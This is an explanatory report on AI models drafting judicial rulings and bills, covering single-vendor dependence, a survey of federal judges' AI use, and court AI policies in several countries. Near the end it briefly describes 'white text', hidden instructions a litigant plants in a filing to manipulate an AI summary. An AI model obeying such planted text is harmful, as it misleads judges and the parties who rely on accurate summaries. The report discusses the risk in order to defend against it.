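# Risks of a single vendor's AI model drafting inside courts and legislatures

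## How judgments and bills are drafted, and where an AI model enters

Judges and legislatures bind people through the wording of the rulings they sign and the statutes they pass. Other people write the first draft of much of this text, including law clerks (usually recent law graduates who work for judges), lawmakers' aides, government lawyers, and interest groups. In the past few years, some of this work has moved to large language models, AI programs that produce text on request. A Northwestern University survey of 112 federal judges, reported by Minnesota Lawyer (2026), found that more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work.

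A few companies develop the leading models, so a court or legislature that drafts with AI may come to rely on one company's model. AI drafting has already caused some harm. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out made-up quotes and other errors. The separate concern that a supplier could shape legal reasoning through its model rests on experiments and argument rather than recorded cases.

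### How a ruling is made

One party files a motion, a request that the court do something, and the other files a brief against it. Each side cites earlier decisions and presents the facts in its own favor. The papers then go to the judge's office, called chambers. The Federal Judicial Center's *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020), written for new clerks in the US federal courts, describes what usually happens next but notes that no two judges use their clerks in exactly the same way.

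The clerk reads the motion and the responses, checks the authorities the lawyers cited, and searches independently for controlling precedent they missed. The clerk then writes the judge a memo covering the facts, the legal standard, the arguments and often a recommended result. The judge may hear oral argument. Once the judge has decided, the clerk drafts an order or opinion for the judge's approval. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers Effective Writing Tips for the Judicial Interns and Law Clerks* (2018) describes a typical sequence in which the clerk outlines, the judge comments, the clerk drafts, the judge comments again, and perhaps a second clerk reviews. Someone checks that every citation is accurate and that each case supports the point it is cited for. The judge signs the order, the court's administrative office enters it in the record and notifies the lawyers, and the losing side may be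 able to appeal to a higher court.

The Federal Judicial Center tells clerks, "Decision making remains exclusively your judge's responsibility." Judges vary widely, however, in how much of the writing they do. Some direct the winning party to write the order, which a clerk then reviews. Judges therefore already sign text that others wrote, but with safeguards. The judge hired the clerk and can question her. When a party writes the order, everyone knows whose interest it serves, and the losing side usually gets to check the wording against the judge's decision. A model's draft has none of these safeguards unless the court adds them.

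### How a bill is made

A bill begins as a policy idea, which can come from anywhere. Many people may help draft a bill for the US Congress, but only a member may introduce it (Congressional Research Service, 2008). Members can ask legislative counsel, who are nonpartisan lawyers, to turn a proposal into legal text. According to the guide *Before Drafting*, a drafter should prepare by defining the problem, developing the policy in enough detail to write law from, asking whether it needs legislation, and researching existing law.

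State practice is similar. In Colorado, the drafting attorney typically contacts the sponsor to discuss the bill's purpose and scope, and often researches the topic before writing, according to LegiSource's *How a Bill Becomes a…Bill! An Inside View of Drafting*. The Montana Legislature tells its members that staff make sure the draft has the proper format, style and legal form, and that the sponsor introduces the bill by signing and submitting the final draft. Committees and the full chamber then amend the text and vote on it.

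Professional drafting is mostly optional in the US House of Representatives. No House rule requires a member to use legislative counsel for a bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*. The main exception is certain floor amendments, for which the Rules Committee's guidelines tell members to seek counsel's help. A member's staff or an outside group can therefore use an AI model to draft a bill before any professional drafter sees the text.

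The two processes also differ in when review happens. Opponents can read and amend a bill before it binds anyone, but a ruling generally takes effect before a higher court reviews it, and that review happens only if someone appeals.

### Where a model can enter

The same five tasks come up in both kinds of institution.

| Task | In a judge's chambers | In a legislature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Briefs, transcripts, case records | Testimony, reports, long bills |
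| Research | Precedents and statutes | Existing law, similar bills elsewhere |
| First draft | Memo, order, opinion, jury instructions | Bill, amendment, explanatory statement |
| Editing | Clarity and the judge's style | Format and legal style |
| Checking | Citations, quotations, facts in the record | Cross-references, conflicts with existing law |

Judges in the United States already use AI for most of the tasks in the chambers column. The ABA Journal reported that Scott Schlegel, an appellate judge in Louisiana, uses it to search case records and summarize testimony. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses it to build case timelines, suggest questions for the parties, and check her orders for invented cases before she issues them. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that judges also use AI for jury instructions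 and procedural histories. *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (Mihalovich and Johnson, 2026) reports that six judges in Los Angeles and their research attorneys have been testing a product called Learned Hand to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings.

Thirteen judges who were early adopters of generative AI gave interviews for the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*. Each used it differently, but all agreed that judges must remain "the deciders."

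Research is hard to separate from the decision because it comes first and limits what the judge decides from. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 whether a federal agency had adequately answered objections to its withdrawal of a set of environmental regulations. In 18 minutes, the model searched a docket of 88,800 public comments and produced a structured memo with citations. Ho and Martin called the memo a strikingly useful starting point, but the search record showed that the model had retrieved only the top ten results for each search. A judge who saw only the memo would not have known this. Human clerks can also limit what a judge sees, and the Federal Judicial Center warns them not to skew their research toward the result they prefer.

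### What a large language model does

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates more text, piece by piece, by calculating what is likely to come next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the program and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until it has picked up the patterns. In post-training, they train the model further on selected examples, reward desirable outputs and penalize undesirable ones, often based on human ratings. Developers use this stage to shape how the model answers, what it refuses and how it weighs competing considerations.

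A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a vendor or an institution places before the user's request, usually where the user can't see it. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5 with human judges, prints the system prompt used in its experiment. It begins "You are a federal district judge reviewing an automobile accident case" and tells the model to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law for the damages. The case materials came separately, in the user's request. A system prompt does not change the model's weights, so whoever controls it can rewrite it in minutes.

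Models also hallucinate, which means they present invented text as fact, such as a nonexistent case, quotation or statute. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The first reason they give is that some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The second reason is that, although post-training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance, most tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know." A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise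 identical one that abstains when unsure.

Legal citations look like a bad case of the same problem. The volume and page of an obscure order are about as arbitrary as a birthday, so a model may invent them, but it reproduces the regular format so easily that the invented citation looks perfect.

How far hallucination can be fixed is in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, and attributes some of the problem to human raters, who prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models produce usable signals of their own uncertainty. Legal products commonly search a database and give the model real documents to work from. That should reduce invented cases, but the analysis by Kalai and colleagues also applies to models with search.

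### The supply chain and single-vendor dependence

Four parties are involved in producing a draft with an AI model. The developer trains the underlying model. A seller builds a legal product around it, adding a search function, system prompts and filters. The institution signs the contract and sets the rules for use, and an individual user types the request.

One company can fill more than one of these roles. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, built its CoCounsel Legal product on a software toolkit from Anthropic. A company announcement, TechIntelPro's *Thomson Reuters CoCounsel Reaches 1 Million Users Globally* (2026), lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini as models inside CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters has since become a developer too, and is introducing its own model in a single CoCounsel feature (Thomson Reuters, 2026). The company says it matches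 the model to the task within each product, so a clerk who uses only one product may be reading the output of several models.

Ho and Martin point out that developers do not disclose their choices about training data, fine-tuning and system design. A seller that lacks this information cannot pass it on to a court.

Single-vendor dependence means that an institution's AI drafting relies on one company, either directly or through several products built on that company's model. It can arise in three different ways.

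The most visible way for an AI model to enter is through one contract for a whole institution. Mihalovich and Johnson found that the Los Angeles court has a pilot contract worth roughly $314,000 with the company behind Learned Hand. If the court extended the pilot to every judge, one seller's system prompts and search methods would shape AI drafts throughout the largest county in the country. The product combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the court would depend on one seller but not on one developer, and it would at least have a contract to enforce.

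Several products can also run on the same underlying model. A court might buy a research assistant from one company and a drafting tool from another and think it has diversified, even though both tools send their requests to the same model. Learned Hand and CoCounsel already draw on models from the same three developers.

Many staff may also use the same public chatbot privately. Ho and Martin list personal accounts on consumer terms among the main options judges now have. If forty clerks in a courthouse each use the same chatbot, the court relies on a vendor it never chose, possibly without knowing it. The court also has no agreement with the vendor about what data is kept or when the model changes.

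### A draft order, from upload to signature

In an invented case, a warehouse worker sues her employer in federal court for unpaid overtime. The employer files a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if every fact in the complaint is true, it fails as a matter of law because it doesn't identify a particular week in which she worked more than forty hours. In this example, higher courts have not settled how much detail such a complaint needs, and trial judges have ruled both ways.

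The clerk uploads the complaint and the briefs to a legal AI product. The court decides whether she may do so, and its contract governs what the seller may keep. She chooses what to upload and how to word the request, and the wording matters. If the judge has already decided and she asks for an order denying the motion, the model writes up a human decision. But if she asks for "an order on the motion," the software produces the first answer to the legal question.

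The seller controls the next step. Its product adds a system prompt before her request, perhaps with instructions to write neutrally and to cite only cases from the database, then searches that database and attaches a dozen decisions. The search ranking determines whether those decisions include both lines of cases.

The whole package goes to the underlying model. The developer controls this step through the model's training and the version running that day, though the seller may have some say over the version. For example, the draft might grant the motion and cite six rulings, all by judges who demanded a specific week.

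The clerk then looks up all six cases. Five are real and support the point. The sixth does not exist, so she deletes it. She has checked the citations correctly, but the draft still treats an open question as settled, because checking the cited cases cannot reveal relevant cases the draft omits. To find those, she has to do the research the product was supposed to save her.

The judge can question the draft, rewrite it, reverse its result or sign it, and it becomes an order only when signed. If the signed order ends the case, the worker can appeal. The appeals court reads the order, the briefs and the record. It ordinarily does not see the clerk's request or the first draft, which stay in chambers, or the system prompt and the search ranking, which the clerk never saw either.

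## Which companies supply the tools that judges and lawmakers use

The best count of the AI products judges use comes from a Northwestern University survey of US federal judges, which is also the source of the 60 percent figure given earlier. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. In December 2025, the team emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and got 112 replies. Linna says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first survey of a random sample of federal judges about AI.

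The questionnaire listed twelve products and asked how often each judge used them in judicial work. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Product | Seller | Judges who had used it (of 112) | Weekly or daily users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research | Thomson Reuters | 43 (38%) | 15 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 32 (29%) | 5 |
| CoCounsel | Thomson Reuters | 23 (21%) | 9 |
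| Copilot | Microsoft | 17 (15%) | 3 |
| Gemini | Google | 17 (15%) | 3 |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | LexisNexis | 9 (8%) | 2 |
| Grok | xAI | 5 (4%) | 1 |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | 3 (3%) | 0 |
| Claude | Anthropic | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Vincent AI | vLex | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Harvey | Harvey | 0 | 0 |
| Legora | Legora | 0 | 0 |

Of the 112 judges, 69 had used at least one of these products, but only 25 used any of them weekly or daily.

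Few judges said they used the tools for drafting. Of the 110 who answered a question about tasks, 30 percent used AI for legal research and 15.5 percent for reviewing documents. Two judges (1.8 percent) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders, opinions and jury instructions, and three used it to edit them. The table's figures on sellers therefore mostly describe research tools and don't show how many rulings were written with AI.

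Actual use could be higher. Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves (39.8 percent said that others in chambers used it for research), and some admitted they didn't know what their staff did. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did. Judges also had a reason to underreport their use, since the survey came after what one respondent called "very public instances of the judiciary getting burned."

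Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed product later ticked "I don't use AI in my work," and three of them were weekly users. Jaitley and colleagues suggest that this was an oversight, or that the judges used the products too little to count it. Some judges may also not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI, since the questionnaire didn't define the term. If so, a court can come to rely more on an AI supplier through a database its judges have used for years, without anyone deciding to adopt AI.

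The sample is small, so a result of 50% would have a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in sampling, and more than three-quarters of the judges who received the survey didn't reply. Judges enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to respond, or those with something to hide less likely. Only six appeals judges responded, and the survey left out state judges, who make up most of the country's judges.

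### How much of the use goes to one company

Two of the three most-used products belong to Thomson Reuters. The published results don't show exactly how many judges used both, but they do limit the possible range.

Thomson Reuters' AI tools reached between 43 and 66 judges, or 38 to 59 percent of all respondents. The lower figure is correct if all 23 CoCounsel users also used Westlaw's AI tools, and the higher if none did. Among the 69 judges who had used any listed product, the range is 62 to 96 percent. Among the 25 regular users, it is 15 to 24 judges, or 60 to 96 percent. OpenAI came second, with 32 judges using ChatGPT, so Thomson Reuters led among the respondents even if its two groups of users overlapped completely.

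The survey counted how many people used each product, so its figures are not market shares and need not add up to 100 percent. A judge who used four products appears four times in the table, and someone who tried CoCounsel once counts as much as someone who opens it every morning. The figures also leave out what courts paid and how much the clerks used each product.

Jaitley and colleagues think "vendor familiarity and perceived reliability" may strongly shape which tools judges are willing to use. But familiarity may be a poor guide to quality. Ho and Martin report that Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Survey, a feature for comparing laws, found less than half as many federal crimes in the US Code as Google's Gemini Deep Research did, and hallucinated 121 provisions. In August 2026 they had the Westlaw feature and Claude Fable 5 compare ten states' laws on open government meetings. Claude also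 made mistakes, but its answer was substantially more complete and accurate for at least seven states.

Those tests cover one Westlaw feature and one kind of task, so they don't show that CoCounsel is worse than Claude at summarizing a brief. Ho and Martin are also arguing for courts to get access to general-purpose models. A court that wants better evidence will have trouble finding it, because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters opted out of other efforts to compare products.

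### Whose model writes the answer

The table counts sellers. The count would look different if it were possible to trace each answer to the underlying model that produced it.

In March 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) described a version of CoCounsel Legal rebuilt around Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The company's technology chief, Joel Hron, said that Claude provides reasoning "at the foundation layer" and that Thomson Reuters builds a governed system around it. In the survey, 23 judges reported using CoCounsel and one reported using Claude. The survey predates the rebuilt version, so it can't show how many of those 23 were reading Claude's output. If they all moved to the new version, 23 or 24 respondents would be using Anthropic's technology, depending on whether the judge who reported using Claude also uses CoCounsel.

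CoCounsel also uses OpenAI's and Google's models, so Thomson Reuters could shift work to another developer if one raised its prices or withdrew a model. The judge doesn't make that choice and may not know about it.

Thomson Reuters launched its own model, Thomson, in August 2026. According to Thomson Reuters (2026), the company further trained an existing open-source model on material from Westlaw and its other publications, spending $40 million on staff and computing. The company has used less than 10 percent of its content so far. It says the CoCounsel feature that runs on Thomson can answer up to 100 questions about up to 10,000 documents and present the answers in a table.

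Thomson Reuters' stated reasons for building Thomson are similar to the reasons a court might worry about its suppliers. The company wants to answer for itself how a model is trained, "what behaviors and biases live inside it" and where it runs. In LawSites' *Thomson Reuters CEO Steve Hasker on the Next Generation of CoCounsel* (2026), Hasker said the model gives the company "a degree of flexibility," since parts of CoCounsel could run on Thomson and others on Anthropic's toolkit. For a court, though, the change would move control from one company to another. That transfer would also be incomplete, because Thomson Reuters did not do the original pre-training and its model started with whatever the base model had already learned.

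Thomson's quality is hard to judge from outside the company. Hasker said it was starting to outperform the latest models on specific legal tasks, and the launch announcement described it as on par with them across a range of tasks. Both statements rest on the company's own evaluations. The announcement also quotes Jonathan Choi, a law professor who tried Thomson, ChatGPT and Claude on hard corporate tax questions from his class. All three answered correctly, and he preferred Thomson's responses overall, partly because they linked to treatises.

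The survey also recorded the other products by brand, so it cannot show whether the nine judges who used Lexis's tools or the 17 who used Copilot were reading text from the same developer's model as their colleagues on ChatGPT. It also cannot show which model generated the answers for the 43 who used Westlaw's AI research. A court that wants to know how varied its sources are has to ask each seller which models it uses, for which tasks, and whether that can change without notice.

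### Model developers start selling to lawyers

The developers whose models are used in legal products are now starting to serve legal users directly, as Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* describes. Four large AI companies released dedicated legal offerings in 2026.

Anthropic released its legal tools first, in May. LawSites' *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI to Develop Products* (2026) reports that they included more than 20 connectors linking Claude to software that law firms and legal departments already use, and 12 plugins for specific practice areas. Google followed in August with Gemini Enterprise for Legal.

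OpenAI released Astra for Law on September 17. According to Reuters' *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026), it combines the GPT-6 Astra model, an index of US cases, statutes and regulations, and specialized instructions for legal analysis and writing. OpenAI supplies all three, whereas in the overtime case described earlier, the developer controlled the model and the seller controlled the search and the instructions.

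Harvey and Legora, which sell AI products to lawyers, will also be able to build on Astra for Law. No judge in the survey used either product, so the immediate effect on chambers is probably small. OpenAI is offering access to selected law firms first, and the users Reuters describes are law firms and legal software companies, not courts. But law firms write the briefs that judges work from, so a judge who bans AI in chambers, as one in five respondents did, will still read arguments that lawyers researched with AI.

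Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on October 15. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that it adds more than 20 legal skills to Copilot, including reviewing contracts, drafting memos from approved templates and building case chronologies. Its advantage is that lawyers already work in Word. Over six months of early access, more than 1,800 people used the contract-editing tool and kept roughly seven in ten of its suggested edits. The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the edits were correct, and Microsoft released no results from an independent legal benchmark.

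Microsoft made the skills available to Copilot customers worldwide on launch day. A court or legislature that already pays for Copilot could therefore acquire a legal drafting tool without holding a new procurement or asking the usual procurement questions. However, most of the skills concern contracts, and none is specifically for bills or judicial opinions.

Older legal technology companies have responded by connecting their products to the new platforms. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) lists the known partners for ChatGPT, including the document manager NetDocuments, the evidence-review company Everlaw and the free case-law database CourtListener. Eleven companies on this incomplete list, including Harvey, Legora and Thomson Reuters, are also Microsoft partners for Copilot.

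A connection of this kind is different from building a product on someone else's model. When a lawyer works in ChatGPT and calls up a connected database, the database supplies documents and ChatGPT typically writes the answer. The lawyer may be able to choose among dozens of legal databases and still have every answer written by one developer's model. But a database that connects to several platforms makes it easier for her to leave any one of them.

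Thomson Reuters sells to judges and uses Anthropic's toolkit in CoCounsel. It also competes for lawyers' attention with Anthropic, which sells to them too. In May, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that users could reach CoCounsel from inside Claude. The company is also training a model that could replace some of what it buys from Anthropic.

### Products made for judges

Learned Hand, which runs the Los Angeles pilot, sells only to courts. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, is a former federal appeals court clerk who also worked at the surveillance technology company Palantir. LawNext's *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (2026) describes software that organizes case materials, flags misleading statements by lawyers, and drafts orders and bench memos, the documents that brief a judge on a case. These tasks bear much more directly on the ruling than the research that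 most surveyed judges reported.

The Michigan Supreme Court signed a contract for the software in August 2025. Learned Hand (2025) says the court first ran a pilot comparing the software's work with the court's own work from past cases. In California, Mihalovich and Johnson found that Riverside County has a $10,000 agreement that gives seven civil and probate attorneys access. The attorneys mainly use it for research memos, and the court's chief executive said they were not using it for tentative rulings.

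The Los Angeles court is larger, with nearly 600 judicial officers in 36 courthouses and about 1.2 million new cases a year, according to Learned Hand. A court spokesperson told Mihalovich and Johnson that the pilot used motions judges had already decided, but the contract allows tests on live cases. It also covers two kinds of criminal motion: requests to keep evidence out of a trial, and requests by convicted people for another chance to challenge the result.

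According to Klapper's biography on Stanford Law School's *Shlomo Klapper* page, the software is "currently deployed" with the Michigan Supreme Court, the Los Angeles court and courts in ten states serving over 20 million Americans. But the Los Angeles spokesperson said the court was "several months, if not years, away" from implementing such a tool. The 20 million figure counts people who live in the areas those courts serve, so it doesn't show how many cases the software has been used in.

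Learned Hand says it tests its software for bias and accuracy, but it had not published results when Mihalovich and Johnson wrote about it in spring 2026. Klapper argued that people can test a machine for bias, and that this is an advantage over human judges. He didn't claim that the software was free of bias. His argument is reasonable, but testing helps a court only if someone other than the seller can run the tests or at least see the results.

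Learned Hand makes its product only for judges but relies on the general-purpose developers for its models. It also faces larger competitors. Roughly a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered Mihalovich and Johnson's records requests said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Clio, which now sells the Vincent research tool, has hired a former chief justice of the Michigan Supreme Court as its general manager for the judiciary, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*.

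Unlike these buyers, South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model. Ho and Martin put the cost at more than $7 million and say the court is training it on internal data, for use in sentencing. They doubt that US courts, which struggle with staffing and basic document management, could do the same.

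## What courts allow judges and staff to do with AI

Few courts can afford to build their own model, so most write rules for using vendors' products. Courts generally agree that judges may not let AI make their decisions, but they disagree about whether AI may do legal research, which products staff may use, and whether to tell the parties that a model helped write a ruling.

### Who sets the rules and how far they bind

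A task force of judges, court executives, and technology and chambers staff sent interim guidance on AI to the US federal courts on July 31, 2025. The guidance became publicly known that autumn, when Judge Robert Conrad, who directs the courts' central administrative office, described it in a letter to a senator who had asked about two judges' faulty AI-assisted orders. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that a spokesperson declined to release a copy, so Conrad's letter is the main public account. He wrote that the guidance allows experiments with AI, cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" and recommends "extreme caution" on novel legal questions. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the guidance is voluntary.

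Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, according to Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a co-author of the Northwestern survey. In Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), he also called courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI products for judges.

Individual judges also set rules for their own chambers. In their December 2025 survey, Jaitley and colleagues found that about a third of judges permitted or encouraged AI use in chambers, 20.4 percent formally prohibited it, 17.6 percent discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1 percent had no official policy. Counting those who only discouraged it, 41.7 percent had no official policy more than four months after the national guidance went out. Two clerks in the same courthouse can therefore work under opposite rules, and a litigant may not know which rule applies to her case. Nearly half of the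 judges (45.5 percent) said court administrators had not offered them AI training.

The Judicial Council of California has set stricter rules for its courts, though looser ones for deciding cases. Its *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) required every court that didn't ban generative AI to adopt a policy by December 15, 2025. The policy must cover staff use for any purpose, but judges' use only outside their "adjudicative role," which means deciding cases. For that role, the Council issued a separate standard that uses "should" instead of "must." A research attorney who uses AI to draft a tentative ruling must therefore take reasonable steps to verify it, while a judge who drafts the same ruling with the same product is only advised to do so, although the ordinary ethics code still applies.

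*Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) announced one policy for all of the system's judges and staff. The policy requires them to complete a training course before using generative AI for court work. New York is thus an exception to what Law360 reported in June 2026, when the National Center for State Courts said it knew of no state court system that specifically mandated AI training for judges.

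The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), issued by senior judges, covers judges, their clerks and other support staff in England and Wales. The judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, added in October 2026, explains how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, it keeps the same basic position that AI may support court work but not replace judicial decisions. In Rose (2026), *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, the incoming Master of the Rolls, the senior judge for civil justice, described the approach as "cautious but positive".

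Brazil has the most detailed rules of these five systems. The National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça), which oversees the country's courts, set them in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The resolution has 47 articles and an annex that sorts uses by risk. A national committee monitors compliance and can set deadlines for corrections, but the resolution states that this monitoring is not disciplinary.

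| | US federal courts | California | New York | England and Wales | Brazil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted tasks | Experiments, but not core judicial functions | Each court decides | Drafting, editing and summaries, but not deciding | Summaries and administration; legal research and analysis not recommended | Drafting on the judge's instructions; stricter rules for riskier tasks |
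| Approved tools | Local courts decide | Each court decides | Central list only | No list; secure tools on work devices | Court-provided tools preferred; private subscriptions if the court has none |
| Checking | Independent verification recommended | Reasonable steps: required of staff, advised for judging | Thorough review required | Required before use | Judge must verify and review |
| Disclosure | Consider it | Required if public material is entirely AI output; for judging, consider it | No duty in the policy | Not generally required | Optional in the ruling; internal log required |
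| Confidential data | Recommendations, unpublished | Not in public systems | Not in public tools, and no court filings either | Not in public chatbots | No sealed data in outside models unless anonymized or otherwise protected |
| Control over vendor or model | Procurement suggestions, unpublished | No clause | Warning that listed tools may become unavailable | No clause | Model versions displayed; "technological non-dependence" |

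### Which tasks a model may do

These courts differ most on legal research. It was the most common use of AI among the US federal judges in the survey, but the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary does not recommend it. The English guidance allows a judge to use AI to remind herself of material she would recognize as correct, but calls it a poor way to find new information that she can't verify independently. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis because current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning."

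That reason dates from October 2025 and will weaken as models improve, which Ho and Martin's 2026 tests already suggest. The concern about verification will last longer, because a judge who doesn't know an area of law has trouble noticing what even a well-written research memo left out.

The New York State Unified Court System considers general-purpose AI unsuitable for legal writing and legal research. Its policy permits AI for first drafts of documents such as policy memos and letters, and for summaries that prepare for legal writing. The District of Columbia's courts are more permissive. The uses permitted in their guide for support staff include legal research, document analysis, and predictions of case outcomes and reoffending, according to Murph (2026), in *Guardrails First*. Their policy still forbids users to delegate decisions to any AI tool.

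Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça tries to distinguish AI that assists judges from AI that decides cases. It treats drafting support as low risk if the judge supervises it, gives the instructions, especially on the merits of the case, and produces the final version. A system is high risk if it weighs evidence or forms conclusions about how a law or precedent applies to particular facts. Courts must audit high-risk systems and assess their effects, and may not use private or outside language models for high-risk purposes.

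Suppose the judge in the overtime case described earlier has decided to deny the motion. A clerk who then asks the model for an order denying it would probably stay on the low-risk side. If she asks for "an order on the motion," the model has to apply the law to the worker's complaint, and a natural reading of Brazil's rules would bar a commercial model from doing that. The two requests differ by only a few words, so enforcement depends on someone being able to see the request.

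The Brazilian scheme has a weakness, however, because it also treats finding relevant precedents as low risk, along with tasks that only prepare for a high-risk one. The draft in the overtime case went wrong at that stage, when the search returned only one of two lines of cases. A court could follow the risk classes and still let a vendor's search ranking narrow the question it considers.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether a judge had used AI to assist his decision or to make it. The judge, in Cartagena, had included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in a 2023 ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. The court found no violation of due process because he had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. A court can establish that order of events only if the judge is candid or the records survive. The Constitutional Court also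 ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines, which the council issued in December 2024 as Agreement PCSJA24-12243.

Other courts avoid the problem by forbidding more uses of AI. The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in guidelines that took effect in February 2025, tells its judges not to use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment, to analyze evidence in preparation for them, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. Brazil classifies such editing as low risk if it doesn't materially change the result.

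The High Court of Kerala, in India, adopted a policy for the state's trial courts in July 2025. It allows approved AI tools to assist with specified work but bars their use to reach findings, orders or judgments. Violations can lead to disciplinary action. The bans in New South Wales and Kerala are easier to understand than Brazil's risk classes, but a supervisor who sees only the finished judgment would struggle to enforce any of these rules.

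### Approved tools and confidential data

Most of the detailed restrictions concern data. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the whole world. The Judicial Council of California bars nonpublic information from "public" AI systems, which it defines as those that let outsiders see what the court enters or use it to train a model. A commercial product that keeps the court's data private falls outside that definition, regardless of who controls its answers.

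New York's courts go further and keep a central list of approved products. The October 2025 list included the free version of ChatGPT, though staff were not allowed to enter confidential information or court filings into it. *AI and the Courts*, by the New York judge Lebovits (2026), reports that by May 2026 the courts had removed ChatGPT from the list and blocked it on their devices. That left Microsoft's Azure AI services, Copilot Chat, the fuller version of Copilot (approved but not yet available), GitHub Copilot for programmers, and the translation program Trados Studio. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it supplied everything on the list except the translation program.

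New York's policy shows how a court system can come to depend on a single vendor as a side effect of protecting confidentiality. The policy defines a "private model" as one that is "under UCS [Unified Court System] control" and does not share data with a public model. According to the October 2025 appendix, OpenAI's GPT-4o powers Copilot Chat, so the court can control who reads a clerk's prompt but not how the model answers it.

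The product on the list that judges can use is a general-purpose chatbot, which the policy calls unsuitable for legal research and writing. The court system is still reviewing the AI versions of Westlaw and Lexis. Lebovits argues that New York should invest in them because the whole federal judiciary has had Westlaw with CoCounsel since April 2025, as have judges in 47 states. These tools would give New York's judges linked legal sources and a second supplier alongside Microsoft. But choosing Westlaw would add another large court system to those that already use Thomson Reuters.

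Brazil accepts private subscriptions more readily. If a court offers no AI system customized for judicial work, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça lets judges and staff subscribe to a commercial service. They must take training, and the supplier may not use their data to train models without express authorization. Judges must also report their own use and their staff's to the court, which passes the information to the national committee. Brazil can therefore see whether many judges have independently chosen the same company. The federal guidance in the United States, as Conrad described it, does not require similar reports.

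Software on an approved list can also change after approval. In its policy under the California rule, Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) notes that ordinary programs now have optional generative features, such as AI Assistant in Adobe Acrobat and AI Overview in Google search. New York warns staff of the same development in its appendix and tells them to check the list regularly.

### Checking and disclosure

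All five policies in the table call for checking the output, but they focus on errors in the text. California asks for steps to correct "erroneous or hallucinated output," and New York requires a thorough review for accuracy and bias. The clerk in the overtime case could do both and still miss the contrary rulings.

The English guidance comes closer to addressing omissions. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns that AI answers may be incomplete and requires judges to read the underlying documents themselves. This protects against a bad summary of the evidence, but less against incomplete legal research, because a missing case isn't among those documents. The guidance also warns about "white text," instructions that a party hides in a document where a computer can read them but a person can't. These instructions could manipulate an AI summary of a brief even if the judge reads every visible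 word of it.

Most of these rules favor the judge's privacy over disclosure. The English guidance does so because judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. This treats a model's output much like a clerk's memos, which also stay in chambers. The comparison is fair for confidentiality, but a vendor may supply the same model to hundreds of judges, unlike a clerk, who works for one.

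California requires a label on written work for the public only if the final version "consists entirely of generative AI outputs." Read literally, the rule would let a staff member avoid the label by rewriting one sentence. The state's standard for judges deciding cases only recommends that they consider disclosure. Colombia's Constitutional Court asked for more in T-323, saying that a judge who uses AI should make clear how she used it and where its output appears.

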